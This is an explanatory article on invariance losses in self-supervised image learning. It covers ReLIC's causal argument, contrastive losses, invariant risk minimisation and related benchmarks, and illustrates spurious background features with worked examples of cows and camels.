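# Invariance losses in self-supervised learning: comparing similarity structure to ignore spurious features

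## Representations, similarity and spurious features

An invariance loss is a term in a neural network's training objective that penalises the network for changing the pattern of similarities it assigns among examples when nothing relevant to later tasks has changed. Researchers use such losses mostly in self-supervised learning, which trains a network on unlabelled data, usually images, so that others can later adapt it to their own tasks. The best-documented version is ReLIC, which Mitrovic, McWilliams and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* (2020).

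Cows are the usual example of the problem. People photograph cows mostly on pasture and camels mostly in deserts, so a network can largely tell them apart by checking for green, but it then fails on a cow at the seaside. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, tested a commercial image recogniser on three cow pictures. It labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a picture of cows on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but no animal. For another beach picture, the most specific animal label it gave was "mammal".

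Three pictures are weak evidence, but the paper's real experiment used images from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. A classifier trained on images from ten locations in the American Southwest misclassified 19.06% of new images from those locations and 41.04% of images from nine other locations. The mix of species was similar in both sets, so it probably does not explain the gap. A new location changes the lighting and the camera as well as the scenery, so the gap cannot be attributed to grass and rocks alone. Still, training already included random crops, flips and colour distortions, and these did not close the gap by themselves.

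An invariance loss discourages reliance on spurious features without using labels. For example, one photograph of a cow can be altered to make two copies, one with plenty of pasture in the frame and one cropped tightly around the animal. The method computes how strongly each copy resembles every other available picture, which gives two lists of similarities. The lists should match because both copies show the same animal. If the wide copy resembles everything on grass while the tight copy resembles other cows, the loss is high, and training pushes the network towards features that survive the alteration. The loss can't discourage reliance on grass if pasture fills both copies equally, because the lists then agree.

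### Encoders, views and similarity

We can define the terms with a batch of four photographs. Image A shows a cow on pasture, image B a cow on a beach, image C a camel in the desert, and image D a camel on pasture.

The encoder is the network that turns an input into a vector, called the input's embedding or representation. ResNet-50, the image network that most of this literature uses, produces embeddings with 2,048 entries. A view is a randomly altered copy of an input. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) proposed SimCLR, a method that makes views by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. Two views of each of the four photographs in the batch give eight pictures, labelled A1 and A2 for the first photograph, B1 and B2 for the second, and so on. A1 is the wide crop with a lot of pasture, and A2 is the tight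 crop around the cow.

To compare two embeddings, SimCLR uses cosine similarity, the inner product of the vectors after scaling each to length one:

$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u^\top v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Before computing similarity, SimCLR passes each embedding through a small network, the projection head, which it discards after training. A similarity matrix is the table of all pairwise similarities in a batch. The example below has first views as rows and second views as columns, with invented numbers for an encoder that responds to both animal and ground.

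| | A2 (cow, pasture) | B2 (cow, beach) | C2 (camel, desert) | D2 (camel, pasture) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| B1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| C1 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| D1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

When the same embeddings label both rows and columns and the entries are inner products, mathematicians call the table a Gram matrix.

The softmax turns one example's similarities to a set of candidates into a probability distribution, called the similarity distribution. It divides each similarity by a positive number τ, the temperature, takes the exponential, and divides each result by the sum of the exponentials. For A1 at τ = 0.5, the setting that *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) uses for SimCLR, the distribution over A2, B2, C2 and D2 is 0.46, 0.14, 0.09 and 0.31. A lower temperature exaggerates differences.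 At τ = 0.1, the same similarities give 0.88 for A2, 0.12 for D2 and almost zero for the others.

### The contrastive loss and collapse

A contrastive loss rewards the network for picking out the other view of the same input among views of other inputs. Write $z_i$ for the embedding of image *i*'s first view and $z'_i$ for that of its second. The loss for image *i* in a batch of *N* is then

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z'_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{m=1}^{N}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z'_m)/\tau)}$$

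This is minus the logarithm of the right candidate's share of the similarity distribution. For A1 it is −log 0.46, or about 0.78. The wrong candidates are called negatives. SimCLR also counts the other images' first views as negatives, so each view has six negatives in the batch of four and 16,382 at SimCLR's largest batch size, 8,192 images.

Two views of an image can have the same contrastive loss even when their similarities to other images differ. In the table, the row of A1 holds the similarities of the wide crop, and the column of A2 holds those of the tight crop, which are 0.8, 0.6, 0.0 and 0.2. The softmax of that column is 0.46, 0.31, 0.09 and 0.14, so both views of the cow have the same contrastive loss, 0.78. But the wide crop's most similar wrong match is the camel on pasture, while the tight crop's is the cow on the beach. The contrastive loss treats these wrong matches alike,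 pushing both away. An invariance loss compares the whole distributions and penalises the difference between them. ReLIC adds such a penalty to a contrastive loss.

The penalty does not specify which of the two distributions is better. The encoder could in principle satisfy it by making both views resemble pasture scenes, but the tight crop contains little pasture. The choice of views therefore determines which feature the encoder relies on less.

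An encoder can also make the two views agree in a useless way, called collapse, by giving every input the same embedding. Every similarity is then 1, and every similarity distribution in the batch of four is 0.25 throughout. The contrastive loss rules this out, because a collapsed encoder scores log 4, about 1.39, which is no better than guessing. Other methods use a pointwise invariance term, which penalizes the distance between the embeddings of two views without reference to other examples. Collapse would satisfy this term, so these methods need another safeguard. Barlow Twins and VICReg, for instance, add terms based on the covariance of the embedding's entries, as *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes.

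### Core and spurious features

A core feature is a property of the input that determines the answer to the later task, such as the animal's shape. A spurious feature correlates with the answer in the training data but does not determine it, such as the ground in images of cows and camels. *DDB* (2025) makes a similar causal distinction. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) instead counts an attribute as core if it is part of the object's definition, so limbs are core for "dog", but flowers or a vase that only appear nearby are not.

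Few researchers use a formal causal definition of spurious correlation. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, read 287 papers on the subject and found 12 that did. The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious, given in 126 of the papers, was that it fails to generalise to new data, and authors rarely specified which new data. This affects how to interpret the evidence on invariance losses, because much of it comes from out-of-distribution tests, which use data distributed differently from the training data, and each test depends on someone's choice of what should stay the same.

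Spurious features are harder to define in self-supervised learning, because there are no labels at training time for a feature to correlate with. *Views Can Be Deceiving* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead calls a feature spurious if it correlates strongly with core features in most training examples but is of no use for later tasks. *Pushing the Limits of Self-Supervised ResNets* (Tomasev, Bica and colleagues, 2022), which presents ReLIC's successor ReLICv2, uses the word more loosely, for any feature not directly related to later tasks. ReLIC splits the factors behind an image into content, which matters to later tasks, and style, which does not. If the task is to tell dogs from giraffes, the parts of the animals are content, while background, lighting and camera lens are style.

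A network trained without labels may not learn all the features that a later task could use. In *Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained SimCLR on small pictures of objects, 95% of which carried a type of visual corruption that matched their class. During training, the two views of a picture became similar faster when the picture fitted this correlation than when it broke it. Easy features can lower the loss on most of the data and leave little pressure to learn the rest. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), which covers networks in general, proves in a simplified mathematical model that early in training a network fits a frequent and strong spurious feature faster than the core one.

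Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. If a land surveyor wants to sort the four photographs into pasture and sand, the ground is the core feature and the animal is the spurious one. Zhu and colleagues count 24% of the women and 2% of the men in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, as having blond hair. Either gender or hair colour is spurious there when the task is to classify the other.

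An encoder that has learned to ignore a feature cannot easily supply it when a later task needs it. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, measured this with rotation. They trained MoCo, another contrastive method, on 100 classes of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, and then used a simple classifier to predict from the embeddings which of four orientations an image had. Its accuracy fell from 61.1% to 43.3% when they added random rotation to the alterations that produce the views. Accuracy at naming the object also fell slightly, from 81.0% to 79.4%. Colour poses the same dilemma. Hue shifts and greyscaling are routine alterations, but a bird-watcher needs colour to identify species, as *Feature Dropout* (2022) points out. *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (2021) found that different real tasks benefit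 from different invariances. Mitrovic and colleagues concede in a footnote that whoever chooses the alterations implicitly chooses what counts as style.

### How researchers score an encoder

Most comparisons use linear evaluation, which freezes the encoder, trains only a linear classifier on its embeddings with labelled data, and reports accuracy on test images. Chen and colleagues treat this accuracy as a proxy for the quality of the representation, which is reasonable because a linear classifier can do little more than pick out what the encoder has already separated.

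The accuracy of a classifier trained on an encoder's embeddings is a limited guide to how the encoder handles spurious features, because an embedding can hold core and spurious features side by side. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) tested this on Waterbirds, a test set of land birds and water birds in which the background correlates with the type of bird, and found that a linear layer could predict both the bird and the background well from the same embeddings. Which feature the final classifier uses depends on the labels it is trained on. Hamidieh and colleagues train it on balanced data, without the correlation, whereas Zhu and colleagues train it on the same skewed data as the encoder. An encoder that stores both animal and ground may therefore score well when the classifier's training data are balanced but poorly when they are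 skewed. Average accuracy also hides failures, so studies of spurious features often report accuracy on the worst group, which in a collection of cows and camels might be the few cows on sand.

### Three things called a standard prediction loss

The claim that invariance losses generalise better than standard prediction losses is ambiguous, because at least three different losses go by that description.

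Ordinary supervised learning uses cross-entropy on labels as its loss. The network outputs a probability for each class, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. Labels provide information about which features are relevant. If the network uses the ground to tell cows from camels, pictures of cows on beaches or camels on pasture tend to raise its loss. If such pictures are rare, relying on the ground adds little to the average loss.

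The contrastive loss alone has no such correction. It trains the encoder to distinguish every image from every other, and the background helps with this. A and B show the same kind of animal, and the difference between pasture and beach is an easy way to separate them. Chen and colleagues found a similar shortcut in colour. Crops from one photograph tend to share a colour distribution, so a histogram of pixel intensities is enough to match them. Strengthening the colour distortion from one-eighth of the full setting to the full setting raised SimCLR's linear-evaluation accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2% but lowered a supervised network's from 77.0% to 75.7%. Tomasev and colleagues suspect that leftover background and style information is a main reason contrastive encoders had trailed supervised ones.

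Reconstruction methods train a network to reproduce an image, often after part of it has been corrupted or hidden, and penalise errors in the output. Chen and colleagues object that generating pixels takes a lot of computation and may be unnecessary for learning a good representation. Reconstruction can also preserve spurious features. In a typical photograph of a cow, the pasture covers more pixels than the cow does, so an encoder that discarded the pasture would have a large reconstruction error. The loss therefore pushes the encoder to keep the pasture and does not reward discarding it.

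An invariance loss could therefore outperform one of these baselines and underperform another. Comparing it with the contrastive loss without the penalty is the clearest test, because the two runs then differ only in the penalty. Outperforming cross-entropy is more impressive in practice but harder to interpret.

### Three pairs to compare

A loss that compares patterns of similarity needs two patterns, and researchers have obtained them from three kinds of pair.

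The simplest setup passes two altered views, A1 and A2, through the same network. Because the weights are the same, any difference between the views' similarity distributions comes from the alterations. Mitrovic and colleagues ran one version of ReLIC this way.

Their better-known version pairs a network with its own moving average, as does ReLICv2. The online network is trained to match targets supplied by the target network, which has the same architecture but whose weights are a slow moving average of the online network's weights. Each network processes one view. The two networks differ a little at any moment, but they are not independent, because whatever the online network learns about grass soon reaches the target network.

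The remaining pair consists of two separately trained networks, which share neither weights nor gradients. A loss can compare them on the same unaltered photographs. Losses on this pair match Gram matrices, which contain the similarities between images, because the similarity between A and D is measured on the same scale in both networks. Individual embedding entries are not comparable in this way, since the seventh number in one network's vector has no particular relation to the seventh in the other's. Agreement between the networks cannot come from shared weights, but two networks trained on the same photographs of cows may still agree because both have learned to represent the grass.

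## The causal argument for requiring invariance

Mitrovic and colleagues use a causal model of how images and labels arise to derive the requirement that similarity distributions match. They assume that content and style together generate an image, that only content affects the later tasks, and that content and style are independent, so changing the style does not change the content. They treat augmentations, the random alterations that produce views, as interventions on style. If these assumptions hold, an encoder that has captured content should give the same results whichever augmentation is applied to an image.

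### Content, style and interventions

A causal graph represents direct causes as arrows. For content $C$, style $S$, image $X$ and the label $Y_t$ of a later task $t$, ReLIC's graph is

$$S \rightarrow X \leftarrow C \rightarrow Y_t$$

Style has no arrow to the label, and no arrow connects style with content.

The argument depends on the difference between observing a style and imposing one. Suppose a collection has photographs of 50 cows, 45 of them on pasture, and 50 camels, 5 of them on pasture. Of the 50 photographs with pasture, 90% show a cow, so $p(\text{cow}\mid S=\text{pasture})=0.9$. If an editor pastes pasture behind all 100 animals, half of the pictures with pasture show a cow, so $p^{do(S=\text{pasture})}(\text{cow})=0.5$. The "do" means that the variable is set directly, so its usual causes no longer affect it.

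Pasting in a new background does not change what makes an animal a cow. For any style $s_i$, Mitrovic and colleagues consider the probability of each label given the content:

$$p^{do(S=s_i)}(Y_t\mid C)$$

Replacing the style $s_i$ with another style $s_j$ does not change this probability. They call a representation invariant for the task if it can replace $C$ and this still holds.

In self-supervised training, nobody observes $C$ or $S$, and nobody knows $Y_t$. ReLIC therefore substitutes something available for each. The encoder's output $f(X)$ replaces content, augmentations $a_i$ and $a_j$ replace the two styles, and a proxy label $Y^R$, which a program can assign without human help, replaces the label of the later task. The result is the invariant-prediction criterion:

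$$p^{do(a_i)}(Y^R\mid f(X))=p^{do(a_j)}(Y^R\mid f(X))\quad\text{for all augmentations } a_i, a_j$$

ReLIC's proxy task is to identify which training image a view came from, so the proxy label of photograph A is "A". The network's prediction is the similarity distribution over the candidates. For the photograph of the cow on pasture, the criterion requires the wide crop A1 and the tight crop A2 to have the same similarity distribution. ReLIC enforces this only approximately, by penalizing the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two distributions differ.

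### Refinements and Theorem 1

The criterion concerns single photographs, whereas the later task is to tell cows from camels. Mitrovic and colleagues connect the two through refinements. One classification task refines another if each of its classes lies entirely inside a class of the other. Sorting cats and dogs by breed refines sorting them into cats and dogs, because every poodle is a dog. One task can refine several others. If we sort pictures into aquatic animals, other aquatic things, land animals and other land things, we can recover both the division into animals and non-animals and the division into aquatic and non-aquatic things.

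The finest possible task puts each image in its own class. Every other grouping merges some of these single-image classes, so telling single images apart refines every task on the same set. ReLIC trains on this task, so it doesn't need to know the later one. For example, four photographs can be grouped in 15 ways, including cows against camels ({A, B} and {C, D}) and pasture against sand ({A, D} and {B, C}), and both of these groupings merge single-image classes.

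Theorem 1 of the ReLIC paper then reads as follows. Let $Y^R$ be a refinement of every later task. If $f(X)$ is an invariant representation for $Y^R$ under changes of style, it is also an invariant representation for every later task. The proof writes the probability of a coarse label as a sum over the fine labels:

$$p^{do(s_i)}(Y_t\mid f(X))=\sum_{j}p(Y_t\mid Y^R=j)\;p^{do(s_i)}(Y^R=j\mid f(X))$$

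The first factor does not depend on style, because photograph A belongs to the class "cow" whatever its style. The second factor is the same under $s_i$ and $s_j$ by assumption, so the sums are equal.

With the invented similarities from the batch of four, the wide crop A1 had the distribution 0.46, 0.14, 0.09 and 0.31 over A, B, C and D. Adding the first two entries gives a probability of 0.60 for "cow". The tight crop A2 had 0.46, 0.31, 0.09 and 0.14, which gives 0.77. If training made the two distributions equal, the two probabilities of "cow" would also be equal.

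Real training never makes the fine distributions exactly equal, but the argument still holds approximately when they differ slightly. The probability of a coarse label can change by at most the probability that must be moved to turn one fine distribution into the other. Between A1 and A2 that amount is 0.17, which equals the gap between 0.60 and 0.77.

The converse of the theorem is false. Two views could both give "cow" a probability of 0.77 while one gives more probability to photograph A and the other to photograph B. Invariance on single images is therefore stricter than the later task requires. Mitrovic and colleagues expect coarser refinements, which one could build from metadata, to need less data.

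In practice, the invariance also has to hold for new photographs, which Theorem 1 does not establish. A refinement is defined on a fixed set of images, and a new photograph of a cow has no proxy label in that set. Whether the invariance extends to it is a question of ordinary generalisation.

### Stability without accuracy

Theorem 1 guarantees stable predictions, which need not be correct. A collapsed encoder meets the criterion perfectly, because its similarity distribution is uniform under every augmentation. The theorem applies, and the probability of "cow" is the same under every style, but it is 0.5 whether the image shows a cow or a camel.

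The paper's theorem claims that $f(X)$ "generalizes to" the later tasks, which is more than is proved. In a footnote to the published version, Mitrovic and colleagues add the missing condition that the representation must capture a refinement of those tasks. They argue that it then captures the coarser tasks too, because the refinement requires more information. This is right, but the invariance criterion does not make the encoder capture anything, so in ReLIC the contrastive loss has to do that.

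In an appendix, Mitrovic and colleagues give a separate argument about accuracy for a simplified ReLIC with a pointwise invariance term. Two photographs of stingrays may be similar enough that some augmentation of one looks almost like some augmentation of the other. Keeping each photograph's embedding close to those of its augmented copies then brings the two photographs' embeddings together. With enough such overlaps, the embeddings of a class cluster tightly, which an existing bound from learning theory links to low classification error. But the derivation doesn't refer to classes, so if the augmented copies of a cow and a camel overlap, their embeddings are also brought together. The argument therefore works only where overlaps occur mostly within classes.

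A sharper result on what the two losses achieve together comes from von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. They define content as whatever the augmentations never change, and style as whatever they may change. For an encoder $g$, an image $x$ and its augmented copy $\tilde{x}$, they study the loss

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x)-g(\tilde{x})\rVert^2-H(g(x))$$

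The first term pulls the two embeddings together. The second rewards high entropy $H$, which spreads the embeddings of different images as evenly as possible. They prove that an encoder that minimises this loss retains all the information about content and none about style beyond what content implies. If the embedding depended on style, it would change whenever the style changed, which the first term penalises, and if it dropped part of the content, it would be less spread out than it could be.

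The proof relies on strong assumptions. The image must determine its content and style uniquely, every style variable must have some chance of changing, the embedding must have exactly as many entries as there are content variables, and the data must be unlimited.

This result weakens ReLIC's claim that minimising the contrastive loss alone does not guarantee generalisation and that training must enforce invariance explicitly. Mitrovic and colleagues cite Theorem 1 for this claim, but the theorem gives only a sufficient condition for stability and does not show what happens without the penalty. According to von Kügelgen and colleagues, the contrastive loss with very many negatives approximates their objective, so under their conditions it would isolate content with no further penalty. The causal argument therefore supports invariance as a goal but does not settle whether an explicit penalty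 is necessary. A penalty may still help in finite training runs, where the contrastive loss can leave differences like the one between A1 and A2.

### Where the premises fail

The causal argument assumes that a single division into content and style works for every later task, with only content affecting those tasks. Colour breaks this assumption if the tasks include naming both car models, for which paint is style, and bird species, for which plumage is content. Theorem 1 still applies formally, because a blue tit recoloured brown keeps the proxy label of the original photograph. An encoder that meets the criterion gives the bird the same species probabilities in every colour, so it has to recognise the bird by shape and pattern. This helps with naming cars but makes naming birds harder, and more training would not fix this because the two tasks conflict. As the range of later tasks widens,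 fewer features can safely count as style.

**Backgrounds.** Theorem 1 assumes invariance under every style, but training covers only the styles that the augmentations can produce. ReLIC uses random crops, horizontal flips, colour shifts, greyscaling, blurring and solarisation, which inverts bright pixels. None of these replaces pasture with sand. A colour shift can turn grass brown and a crop can remove most of it, but the texture of grass around a cow's legs will often survive in both views, so the encoder can keep relying on it. Mitrovic and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of augmentations cannot generate all styles and recommend a large and diverse one. The argument also assumes that augmentations preserve content, but the smallest crops keep only 8% of the picture, which may contain no part of the cow.

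Taken literally, the premise that content and style are independent rules out the spurious correlations that motivate the method. If animal and ground were independent, cows would stand on pasture no more often than camels do, and the ground would not predict the label. The two may be dependent because content influences style, as when farmers keep cows on grass, or because something else, such as the country where the picture was taken, influences both.

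Invariance under imposed styles survives this correction, because imposing a style by hand breaks its link with content. Von Kügelgen and colleagues build the dependence into their model. In place of independent content and style, they write

$$c=f_c(u_c),\qquad s=f_s(c,u_s)$$

where $u_c$ and $u_s$ are independent sources of chance. Content $c$ can thus shape style $s$, though not the reverse. They interpret an augmented image as the answer to a counterfactual question: what would this same photograph have looked like if chance had produced a different style and left the content alone? Their proof holds under this dependence, so ReLIC's independence premise is stronger than a defence of invariance requires.

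When content influences style, a researcher who can predict style from an embedding has not shown that the encoder responds to style itself. Von Kügelgen and colleagues simulated data with five content and five style variables, trained an encoder with a contrastive loss, and then tried to predict all the variables from its embeddings. They could explain at least 98% of the variance in content in every setting. For style, they could explain 7% when the variables were independent and every style variable changed between views, but 80% in the most complex setting, where content influenced style. Knowing that an animal is a cow is enough to guess that it stands on pasture, so a researcher could predict the background fairly well even from an embedding that contains only content.

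Dependence also means that invariance discards useful information. If fog hides half of the animal, the pasture is real evidence that it is a cow, at least in data that resemble the training set. An encoder that ignores the ground loses this evidence but is more stable on other data.

### Invariant risk minimisation

A year before ReLIC, *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a closely related idea for supervised learning. The model learns from several environments, which are labelled datasets collected under different conditions. For example, 80% of the cows might stand on green pasture in one country and 90% in another. The correlation between cows and green is strong in both, but it varies, which is a sign that it is spurious. Shuffling the datasets together before training, as people usually do, loses this information.

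Their method, IRM, looks for a representation on which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every environment. With $\Phi$ for the representation, $w$ for the classifier and $R^e$ for the average loss in environment $e$, the problem is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar{w}}R^e(\bar{w}\circ\Phi)\ \text{for every } e$$

This is hard to solve, so the practical version, IRMv1, fixes the classifier and penalizes the gradient of each environment's loss with respect to the classifier. If the classifier is optimal in an environment, that gradient is zero.

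Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the principle with an example in which $X_1$ causes the target $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. $X_1$ and the noise in $Y$ have the same variance, $\sigma^2$, which differs between two environments. The table gives the least-squares regression weights in each environment, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Variables used to predict $Y$ | Weights at $\sigma^2=10$ | Weights at $\sigma^2=20$ |
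|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on the cause has the same weight in both environments. Ordinary training on the pooled data relies mostly on $X_2$ because $X_2$ follows $Y$ more closely here, so it fails if a new environment changes how $X_2$ arises. A regression on no variables, the counterpart of the collapsed encoder, is also invariant, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out, but it predicts poorly.

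IRM needs labels and records of which environment each example came from. ReLIC needs neither, because it makes its own environments by augmentation. This also lets it compare the same photograph under two styles, whereas in IRM each photograph belongs to one environment and only the overall correlations differ between environments. However, IRM can exploit differences that no augmentation produces. If one environment has more cows on sand than another, the data contain evidence about the ground that random crops and colour shifts may never supply.

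*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyzes how many environments IRM needs. In its model, some features relate to the label in the same way everywhere, while the averages of the others, called environmental features, vary between environments. The analysis assumes unlimited data from each environment. If images depend linearly on the features, IRM recovers the ideal invariant predictor when there are more environments than dimensions of environmental features. With fewer, its solution relies on environmental features, and some predictor that uses only those features has a lower training loss than the ideal one. If backgrounds varied in 100 independent ways, IRM would therefore need at least 101 environments, and few datasets have that many.

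The nonlinear case is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that is nearly optimal under the penalised IRM objective and almost indistinguishable from the ideal predictor on the training data. In a test environment different enough from the training environments, it makes nearly the same predictions as a predictor from ordinary training. If the correlations are reversed in that environment, its accuracy is close to zero. These theorems do not cover ReLIC, which uses no labels and trains on matched pairs of views. But ReLIC has a similar weakness, because a penalty that is zero on every augmentation used in training does not constrain the model on styles far from those augmentations.

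Other objections concern the practical version of IRM. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the linear form of IRM can miss natural invariances even on simple problems modelled on its motivating examples, and can then generalise worse than ordinary training. They also find it extremely sensitive to which examples are in the sample.

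The useless invariant solution also appears in experiments. In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), one way of fitting IRMv1 ended with a training and test loss of 0.69 on three classification tasks. That is ln 2, the loss of a network that always gives each of the two classes a probability of one half. A second way of fitting the same objective avoided this on at least one of the tasks, with a training loss of 0.40 and a test loss of 0.51, so the principle does not always lead to this failure.

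The best-known empirical challenge is *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), which introduced the DomainBed test suite. The paper compared nine methods, including IRM, on seven image collections with several environments each. It held out one environment at a time for testing and trained 45,900 networks in total. Carefully tuned ordinary training matched or beat the state of the art throughout. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, ordinary training averaged 85.7% accuracy, against 84.5% for the best earlier result the paper lists.

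Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trace part of the confusion in the field to how papers choose settings such as the weight of a penalty. By definition, nobody has validation data from an unseen environment, and papers that do not explain how they chose their settings may have used the test data to do so. The comparison is weaker evidence against invariance than it seems, because on most of the collections ordinary training already used random crops, flips, colour shifts and greyscaling, much the same alterations that ReLIC treats as interventions on style. Also, by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's account, only one of the seven collections, a set of coloured digits, has environments that probably change how labels relate to images, which is the situation IRM was designed for.

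One later reply keeps the principle but changes what the environments have to agree on. Several successors to IRM require the average loss to be the same in every environment. Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Risk Invariance*, object that this is wrong when some environments contain more difficult cases. If one hospital sees more smokers than another, and smokers are harder to diagnose, even a perfect use of the core features gives different average losses. They therefore weight each example from one hospital by how common its core features are in the other, and the reverse, before comparing the losses:

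$$R^{e_i,e_j}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{e_i}\left[p_{e_j}(x_{\text{inv}})\,\ell(f(x),y)\right],\qquad \text{penalty}=\left(R^{e_i,e_j}(f)-R^{e_j,e_i}(f)\right)^2$$

Here $x_{\text{inv}}$ stands for the core features and $\ell$ for the loss on one example. For linear regression, Wong and colleagues prove that a similar weighting removes all reliance on spurious features if there are more environments than spurious dimensions. Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear result requires the same number of environments. In practice nobody knows the core features in advance, so the method must estimate their frequencies while it trains the predictor. Wong and colleagues offer no guarantee that this converges.

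Wong and colleagues tested weighted risk invariance on coloured digits whose colour predicts one label in training and the opposite label in the test. Some digits had noisier labels than others, and in the harder version the mix of digits also differed between environments. On the harder version, weighted risk invariance reached 74.7% accuracy, IRM 61.3% and ordinary training 51.1%. On five of DomainBed's collections of real images, weighted risk invariance averaged 62.5%, IRM 60.1% and ordinary training 62.0%. Wong and colleagues chose the settings of all methods with validation data from the test environment, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept as a valid benchmark procedure. On one of the five collections, the camera-trap pictures of Beery and colleagues, where the background is a known problem, IRM scored 52.8%, weighted risk invariance 52.7% and ordinary training 51.2%.

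## The loss that compares similarity distributions across two views

ReLIC turns the invariant-prediction criterion into a loss by adding a weighted KL divergence to a contrastive loss.

### ReLIC's objective

Tomasev and colleagues restate the objective more simply than the original paper does. Let $x_i$ be image *i* in a batch of *N*, let $t$ and $t'$ be two randomly chosen augmentations, and let $x_i^t$ be the view that $t$ makes of the image. In slightly condensed notation, the similarity distribution of that view is

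$$p_i^{t,t'}(j)=\frac{\exp\left(\phi(x_i^{t},x_j^{t'})/\tau\right)}{\sum_{m}\exp\left(\phi(x_i^{t},x_m^{t'})/\tau\right)}$$

The view $x_i^t$ is the anchor, $j$ is one candidate, and $m$ runs over all the candidates. The candidates are the views that $t'$ makes of image *i* itself (the positive) and of some other images (the negatives). The temperature is τ, and φ is the similarity score between the anchor and a candidate. The encoder embeds the anchor, and either the same encoder or the target network embeds the candidate. A projection head, which Mitrovic and colleagues call the critic, then maps each embedding to a unit vector with fewer dimensions, and φ is the inner product of the two vectors.

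The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{t,t'}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[-\log p_i^{t,t'}(i)+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_i^{t,t'}\,\|\,p_i^{t',t}\right)\right]$$

The first term is the contrastive loss. The number β sets the weight of the penalty, and the KL divergence between two distributions $p$ and $q$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_j p(j)\log\frac{p(j)}{q(j)}$$

It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. $p_i^{t',t}$ swaps the views, so the anchor is the $t'$ view of image *i* and the candidates appear in their $t$ views. In the similarity matrix for the batch of four photographs, the two distributions for photograph A come from the row of A1 and the column of A2.

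Mitrovic and colleagues first minimise the contrastive loss while keeping the KL divergence below a tolerance ρ, then replace this constraint with a penalty with weight α. They add that any other distance between distributions could replace the KL divergence.

### A worked example

Suppose a photograph shows a cow where a pasture meets a beach. One view of the cow includes the grass and the other includes the sand. The negatives are a camel on pasture and a camel in the desert, so each shares its background with one view of the cow. An encoder that responds to both animal and ground might give the similarities below. The probabilities are computed from them at a temperature of 0.2.

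| Candidate | Similarity to grass view | Probability | Similarity to sand view | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other view of the cow | 0.8 | 0.867 | 0.8 | 0.867 |
| Camel on pasture | 0.4 | 0.117 | 0.0 | 0.016 |
| Camel in the desert | 0.0 | 0.016 | 0.4 | 0.117 |

For the grass view, dividing the similarities by 0.2 gives 4, 2 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1.0, and dividing each by their sum, 63.0, gives the probabilities. The contrastive loss is −log 0.867, or 0.143. The sand view has the same loss, even though the probabilities for the camels differ between the two views.

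The KL divergence between the distributions in the two columns is about 0.203. The positive adds nothing because its probability is the same in both columns. The camel on pasture adds 0.117 × log(0.117/0.016) = 0.235, and the camel in the desert adds −0.032.

To see which way training moves the embeddings, hold the candidates fixed, treat the grass view's distribution $p$ as the target, and let $q$ be the sand view's distribution. The derivative of the KL divergence with respect to the sand view's similarity to candidate *j* is

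$$\frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\partial s'_j}=\frac{q(j)-p(j)}{\tau}$$

The derivative is +0.51 for the camel in the desert and −0.51 for the camel on pasture. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so it moves the sand view's embedding away from the desert camel and towards the pasture camel. When the views swap roles, the grass view's embedding moves away from the pasture camel and towards the desert camel. Each view's embedding therefore becomes less similar to that of the image with the same background.

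The penalty only makes the cow's similarity to the camel equal across the two views. It doesn't specify what that similarity should be, as the next calculation shows, so it need not pull the cow towards the camel.

| Similarities to the positive and the two camels | Contrastive loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.4, 0.0 in one view and 0.8, 0.0, 0.4 in the other | 0.143 | 0.203 |
| 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 in both | 0.240 | 0 |
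| 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 in both | 0.095 | 0 |
| 0.8, 0.0, 0.0 in both | 0.036 | 0 |

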